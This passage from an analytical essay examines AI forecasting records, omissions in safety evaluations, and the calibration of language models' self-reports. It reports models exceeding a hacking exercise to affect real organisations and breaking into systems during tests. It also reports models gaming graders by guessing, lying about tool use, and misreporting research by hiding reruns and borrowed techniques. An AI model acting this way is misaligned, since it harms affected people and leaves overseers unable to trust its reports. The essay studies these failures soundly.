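Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. The group's median forecast was much better than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Reputations without scored forecasts

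Some of the most influential people in the debate about AI have never entered a forecasting tournament. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds in "excruciatingly predictable directions", toward views he had reached years earlier, but he had posted no forecasts there. Jotto999 argued that a real track record needs forecasts registered in advance, wording clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, numerical probabilities, and enough cases to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

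Kokotajlo replied that the quotations didn't show Yudkowsky claiming a great track record. He said someone can think their views on AGI are better than the crowd's without claiming a record that proves it, and that this was true of himself. Jotto999 accepted part of this and changed "claimed" to "implied".

Yudkowsky's reply shows why the wording of a prediction matters. In April 2022, after Metaculus had moved its date for an early form of AGI about five years closer, he wondered aloud what the forecast would look like in three more years. A month later it moved by about as much again, and he called this "a successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A commenter called artifex added that a five-year move within three years was likely anyway. Between July and September 2022,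 the median went from June 2036 to July 2043, and it later moved back to March 2038, so a vague prediction of a big move in either direction would have come true.

Yudkowsky also said he had done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to favour general methods over specialised engineering, but his idea of a small team suddenly taking over the world seemed less plausible to Christiano now that leading AI projects cost billions of dollars. Each side can choose which parts of an old debate to remember, and Yudkowsky's critics can be selective too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists some of Yudkowsky's failed predictions. Garfinkel later explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old documents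 for another purpose, and agreed that readers needed to know this to judge how representative his examples were.

Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast that meets most of Jotto999's criteria. He recorded a 16% probability that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano recorded 8%. AI did reach that standard, and the AI Forecast Ledger lists this as a hit for Yudkowsky, although both men had thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky did better, with a Brier score of 0.71 to Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). Christiano had warned beforehand that the result would be "mostly noise".

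Jotto999 was right that remarks like these can't establish forecasting skill, but the same criteria would rule out most records in this field. AI 2027 gave dates and numbers, but neither it nor the State of AI Report gave a probability for each prediction. People can still learn something from a thinker's unscored judgments, such as Yudkowsky's early view that AGI would be important, as long as they remember that nobody kept count of the thinker's other judgments.

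### What company leaders predicted

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within 12. The first deadline was September 2025, and whether he was right depends on whose code he meant.

If he meant all code everywhere, he was wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction. It gave an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of code. A chatbot is an unusual judge, but its estimate is far enough below 90% that the grade is probably right. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted him more charitably, as meaning code at Anthropic, and concluded in October that even this wasn't true yet.

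The 12-month prediction did better, at least inside Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But Amodei had only said this "may" happen.

A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggested that AI might by then be writing 90% or more of all new code. It also explained that this share is a poor measure because AI now writes many programs that would otherwise not exist. If people write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new programs, AI's share is 90% even though people write as much as before.

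Anthropic made a bigger prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. To make this testable, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed calling the prediction false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. Anthropic gave no probability, so the author assumed about 50%, and put their own at 6%. With those probabilities, Anthropic's Brier score would be 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true, while the author's would be 0.88 if it does and 0.004 if it doesn't.

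The author also calculated that, if Anthropic was right, AI should speed up the company's research engineers by a factor of 1.8 in March 2026 and almost three in June. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of four times for coding, above the predicted figures. But a METR study of a different group of programmers, published in February, measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, on the other hand, probably overestimate the benefit. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of two times. Because there was no agreed way to measure the speedup, both sides could claim that the evidence supported them.

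### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

Good short-range forecasts are some evidence about a person's long-range ones, because they show that the person follows the field and can turn beliefs into sensible numbers. Jotto999 reasonably argued that people with good calibration on three-year questions should have a better chance on 30-year ones, but the available data don't show this. In the persuasion tournament, the correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same on benchmark forecasts as those who expected it later (p = 0.39), though the test was short and could easily have missed a real link.

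People can also agree about the next few years and disagree about what follows. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree partly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI. If both expect a score of 80% next year, that result gives no reason to prefer either view. Most of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 have the same problem because they extended existing trends. The scenario's more controversial step, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, comes later. Evidence about uplift bears more directly on that step, but uplift is among the hardest things to measure.

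A long-range forecast can also fail when most of its parts are right. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive from how much computing power it might need and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the method moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that they had predicted spending and the price of computing power well but had badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Anyone who had graded only the spending and price predictions would have trusted the date too much. Cotra later came third in the AI 2025 survey, so a very good short-range forecaster can still make a large error about the long run.

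The persuasion tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

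## What can safety evaluators and red-teamers leave out at no cost?

Evaluators can usually leave out, without penalty, how many times they tried to make a model misbehave, which version they tested, why they stopped and which results they withheld. Readers need this information to judge a safety report's usual conclusion that testing found no serious risk.

### "Low risk" as a forecast

A company that releases a model because testing "found no serious risk" is predicting that the model won't do serious harm once people use it. Few companies say how much harm would prove them wrong, by what date it would have to happen, or how likely they think such harm is.

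Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* goes further than most by splitting its case on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend, into numbered claims that a critic can challenge one at a time. But it states those claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low". Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

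Putting numbers on these words would help only a little. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in the next six months and "low" means 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, and that outcome is only 1.01 times as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. It would take about 38 years without a catastrophe for the record to be twice as likely under 0.1% as under 1%. Forecasts of rare catastrophes are almost impossible to score in time to be useful, so a testable safety claim has to be about something that happens more often.

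### How many attempts?

If a failure occurs in a fraction $r$ of independent tries, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 1% of tries, a red-teamer who makes 100 tries has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of seeing it at least once and a 37% chance of missing it. If people then make the same sort of request a million times a day, the model fails about 10,000 times a day.

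| True failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An evaluator who sees no failures in $n$ independent tries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 tries and 0.3% after 1,000. If the report omits $n$, readers can't work out any limit.

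The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a test for which we know the total number of runs. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the internet connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, though the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. At a rate of 21%, an evaluator who did only five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

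Real attempts are rarely independent. A hundred rewordings of one request may amount to little more than one attempt, while a skilled red-teamer learns from each failure and may do better in the third week than in the first. Readers therefore need to know the time and skill involved as well as the number of attempts. METR's *Updates* page reports that in 2026 one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and a two-person team spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. If they hadn't, readers could have asked whether three weeks was long enough.

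Leaving out the number of answers collected can also make a model look worse than it is. If a red-teamer publishes one alarming answer without mentioning 5,000 harmless ones, readers may overestimate how often the model gives alarming answers.

### When testing stops, and on which version

Developers often test a model, try to fix what they find, and test again. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the fixes do nothing. Each batch of 100 tries still has a 37% chance of having no failures, so the developer has a 90% chance of getting at least one clean batch in five. A developer who stops at the first clean batch may sincerely believe that the last fix worked. Anyone who saw all the batches would probably notice that the failure rate hadn't changed.

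The tested version can also differ from the one people use. AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so 21% is not an estimate for ordinary users. Results from a model tested with its safeguards on, in turn, don't cover places where the safeguards are off. For example, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

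A careful evaluator can say what a test failed to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR reported this and judged, partly from information from Anthropic, that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. If METR had published only that judgment, readers might have thought the 38 tasks had established it.

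The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July, Anthropic described three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set that contained a fourth case. Anthropic noticed the missing set while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

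The wider scan found the four known cases again, which is limited evidence that it works. A scan that caught only half of such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has checked several of Anthropic's risk claims and has tended to accept the conclusion while criticising the evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR criticised the size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

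In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If the claim is treated as a forecast, it may not hold for the next model, because it rests on limited ability.

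They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods would give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating reduces that chance only to about 9%. If the methods rated a high risk "low" only 10% of the time, it would fall to about 1%.

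METR reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not make the same adjustment.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

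In November METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), reports that the public and private versions differed here too. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with these estimates but omitted the uncertainty about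 them.

### The case for withholding

Some results should stay private. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, and sometimes afterwards. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Evaluators also need companies' cooperation, and a company that expects everything to become public may show them less.

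METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's stated reason is commercial, but it is also a safety reason for anyone worried about the pace of AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

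METR could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a reasonable compromise, since readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word. METR (2026) had a similar arrangement in March, when it received non-public evidence for its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

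These reasons barely apply to the number of attempts. An attacker can learn almost nothing about how to repeat AISI's nine runs from the figure of nine out of 43. A developer can usually publish the failure rate, the version, the dates and the rule for stopping without describing a single attack.

### When the target disappears

A company can also change what it promises to measure. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for handling severe dangers, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in each category, and could release only those that rated "medium" or below after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 "medium" on persuasion, the highest rating that allowed release.

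In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's framework dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. The new version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

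These reasons are defensible, since gradual changes in public opinion don't fit the new criteria well and a company may sensibly keep its strictest procedures for sudden disasters. But after the change, no model can get a "high" rating on persuasion, however persuasive it is. Forecasts about that rating can no longer be checked against an outcome, as happened to one in the AI 2025 survey. OpenAI could have avoided this by continuing to rate a few models on the old scale after it stopped using the rating to decide on releases.

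Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. It listed both changes near the start of the August report, so readers can at least tell that the two reports used different standards.

### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

OpenAI has also produced some of the best scorable safety claims. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model then graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the frequency of each kind became the forecast. OpenAI says its researchers can repeat the measurements on real conversations after release.

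The method has an advantage over traditional tests, which models can usually recognise. When asked whether transcripts came from a test, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations.

The forecasts were informative but uneven. The table compares them with a baseline that assumes no change from the previous model. It shows the behaviour on which the forecast most clearly beat that baseline, and the two on which it did worst relative to it. "Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

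| Incidents per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real product, and they may be able to fix those differences.

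Their headline figure looks better because it counts only rates of harmful content that changed by at least 1.5 times across three releases. In those 13 cases, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, against seven for tests built from difficult past prompts. Across all 27 cases, the method was right 20 times and the tests 16. There is a good argument for ignoring small changes, since many are probably noise, but a company can't do so when deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't yet know which changes will be small.

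The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse.

| Forecasts | Better than difficult prompts | p-value | Better than assuming no change | p-value |
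|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The forecasts actually made before release didn't clearly beat either alternative. Readers can see this only because Williams and colleagues published all three rows. If they had overwritten the March forecasts, the April results would have looked like a strong success for pre-release prediction.

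They also turned "we found nothing new" into a claim that could prove false. They predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of answers. In a sample of roughly 700,000 answers, anything that common should appear about 20 times, and they assumed their search would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The search found nothing new, but the claim doesn't cover rarer events. If a catastrophic failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

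The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, leaving out categories such as business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders can't see that traffic, but OpenAI has explored whether they could use public conversations instead. Forecasts from WildChat, an older public collection, were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to catch a developer whose forecast is wrong by a factor of 20.

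### What an omission can cost now

Developers now face some consequences for their safety claims under new laws in three US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers that materially change their frameworks must publish the new version with a justification, so they could not make a change like OpenAI's removal of persuasion without disclosing it.

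SB 53 lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the original text for five years. An investigator could later check whether the redacted text would have changed a reader's mind.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity would probably cost it more.

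The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Such an inquiry can be costly even if it ends without a penalty.

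A company still pays no fine under SB 53 for a reasonable forecast that turns out wrong. This is probably sensible, because companies fined for honest errors would make vaguer forecasts or none. The incident reports could still help people score those forecasts if they were specific enough. But the main provisions of these laws don't require a company to publish how many attempts its red-teamers made or how many batches of tests came before the clean one.

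Audits could uncover some of this. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the law, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #168*. An auditor with access to the test logs could count the attempts even if the company never published the number, but only if the audit covers the tests as well as the company's written procedures.

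## Can a model's reports about itself be trusted when errors cost it nothing?

A model's reports about itself can't be trusted without a check. Language models tend to overstate how likely they are to be right. Training that penalises overstatement can greatly reduce it, at least on questions with known answers. A model's account of its own work is harder to trust, because a reader often can't verify it without redoing much of the work.

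Models make three kinds of self-report. A model can state its confidence in an answer, such as 80% that a date is correct. It can predict whether it will succeed at a task before starting. It can also describe afterwards what it did and how well it went. The first two are forecasts, so anyone who learns the outcome can give them a Brier score. The third describes the past, but a reader who relies on it is betting that the work will prove sound.

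A model has no money or reputation to lose. The closest equivalent to such a loss is a lower reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a program or another model, scores each output, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. An error is penalized in this sense if it scores lower than another output the model could have given. After release, misleading a user usually has no effect on the model unless its developer uses the conversation for further training, but the model keeps the tendencies that its graders rewarded.

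### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual way of marking tests encourages models to guess when they are unsure. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular AI benchmarks the paper examined, nine were marked this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

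Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40 and scores about 70, so it ranks higher on the leaderboard despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability $c$ of being right then expects

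$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Answering at 60% confidence is then worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average, so the model does better to abstain. Answering at 80% confidence is worth 0.2 points. Under this rule the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser falls to $70 - 90 = -20$.

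The test has to state the threshold, because a model can't adjust its caution to a secret penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to include the penalty, because they think a few separate tests for invented facts would do little good while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues show that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of the models' overconfidence comes from it. They trace some errors to pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but grading that gives no credit for abstaining discourages this.

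### Staking points on an answer

With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, a model that answers a question risks three points to win one. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) varied the penalty for ten open models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and measured how often they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The table shows four of the ten models.

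| Model | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 36.8% | 37.9% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| Llama 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 10.8% |

All ten models made fewer such errors when the penalty rose from 1 to 3. With a penalty of 1,000, a model should answer only if it is more than 99.9% sure, yet eight returned to roughly their original error rate, and only the two Gemma models kept improving. Most of the models seem to have reacted to a modest penalty without working out what a very large one implied.

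Developers can also apply the penalty during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The reward has to be moderate because training does little to encourage attempts at difficult questions if abstaining earns nearly as much as a correct answer.

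A single fixed penalty teaches a model only one confidence threshold. A penalty of $\lambda$ points corresponds to a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may suit a quiz but not medical decisions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), one earlier project trained a separate model for each penalty. The paper's method lets users set the threshold for a single model and largely preserves the model's other abilities.

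### From a penalty to a Brier score

Another solution is to have the model state its confidence and let each user decide whether that is high enough. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this follows from the same penalty. First multiply all the points by $1-t$, so that a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and the numbers stay finite. Then suppose the model states confidence $p$, which counts as answering at every threshold below $p$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

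$$\int_0^p (1-t)\,dt = p - \frac{p^2}{2},$$

and a wrong one loses $p^2/2$. Doubling both gives $2p - p^2 = 1-(1-p)^2$ for a correct answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. Each is one point for being right, if the answer is right, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with exactly this reward. Including the point for being right is important. A model that earned only the Brier part could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both parts, a model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right expects

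$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

so it always does best to give its most probable answer.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but unlike the Brier score, it can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. Suppose it replaced the Brier part of the reward, and a model's best answer had a 30% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 30% confidence would have an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.61 = -0.31$, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. The wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. This problem arises because the model controls the answer whose correctness it predicts, whereas a weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains.

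### What the training changed

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, with the usual reward of one point for a correct answer, and another with the combined reward. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also trained copies on 15,000 mathematics problems.

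Calibration error is, as before, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Usual reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests, after HotpotQA training | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
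| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after mathematics training | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The combined reward made the models' stated confidence far more accurate and lowered the accuracy of their answers by at most a percentage point on the subjects they had trained on. With the usual reward, a model's stated confidence was almost useless. On HotpotQA, that model was wrong 37% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, which is what it would have got by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error fell during training, but apparently only because more of its answers were right.

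The improvement in the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 overstates how much the other model learned about individual questions. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and assigned 62.1% confidence to every answer would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer reporting certainty, and a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model would assign higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

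Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking for more careful thought. When Damani and colleagues told the usual model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without this analysis.

Calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar tests, where the error was still 0.21. On some of them, when asked the same question repeatedly, the model gave contradictory answers with high confidence in each. Good calibration on one subject is therefore weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is reliable on another.

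### Can models predict their own success?

In 2025, models were poor at predicting their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete successfully from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, even though the results of earlier steps should have improved their predictions.

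Barkan and colleagues also had models decide whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. The decisions were roughly rational given the models' own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Suppose success earns one point and failure loses one. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% accepts, because that estimate implies an average gain of 0.4 points. If its real chance is 40%, it loses 0.2 points on average. If failure lost two points instead, the model would still accept, because its estimate would imply an average gain of 0.1 points, but its real average loss would grow to 0.8.

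Repeated scoring in training can correct a model's mistaken belief about itself because training changes the model after each error, but a stake in a single decision doesn't. Similarly, people may bet heavily on a mistaken belief and learn from it only after losing.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models for other predictions about themselves, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it, and which associations they would produce. The models generally did badly, and more capable ones weren't consistently better. Ezra and colleagues suggest that models have a fundamental limitation in reasoning about their own behaviour. That may be too strong, because Damani and colleagues greatly improved one kind of self-report by rewarding it, and developers may never have trained the models in this benchmark to make these predictions.

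### Overstated accounts of work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique for language models. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

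Epoch put the improvement from Sol's technique at 15% of the improvement from the human technique, while Fable 5's technique brought none. A generous reading would put Sol's figure at 35%, but the 15% accounts for its method making training much slower.

When Fable 5 and Sol struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of its measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them.

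A reader who doesn't know about the other runs can't allow for luck, as when a trader reports only the best of many backtests. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or were based on earlier work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence for false statements would not have exposed the problem.

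Newer models that probably had seen the human technique also gave misleading accounts of their work. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that technique. It searched the code it had been given for the technique's name, but didn't mention the technique in its account. A single research task can't show how often models overstate their work. Owen and Bye also say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, though the cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on the account.

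Experts who already know a problem well can catch such overstatements. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both reports because the agents had made little progress on the questions. An agent could have truthfully reported that all its code ran, despite having made so little progress.

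### Pleasing the grader

Scoring a model's self-reports creates an incentive for accuracy, but it also makes the score a target. If the grader rewards reports that look honest, training may produce a model whose reports look honest but are inaccurate.

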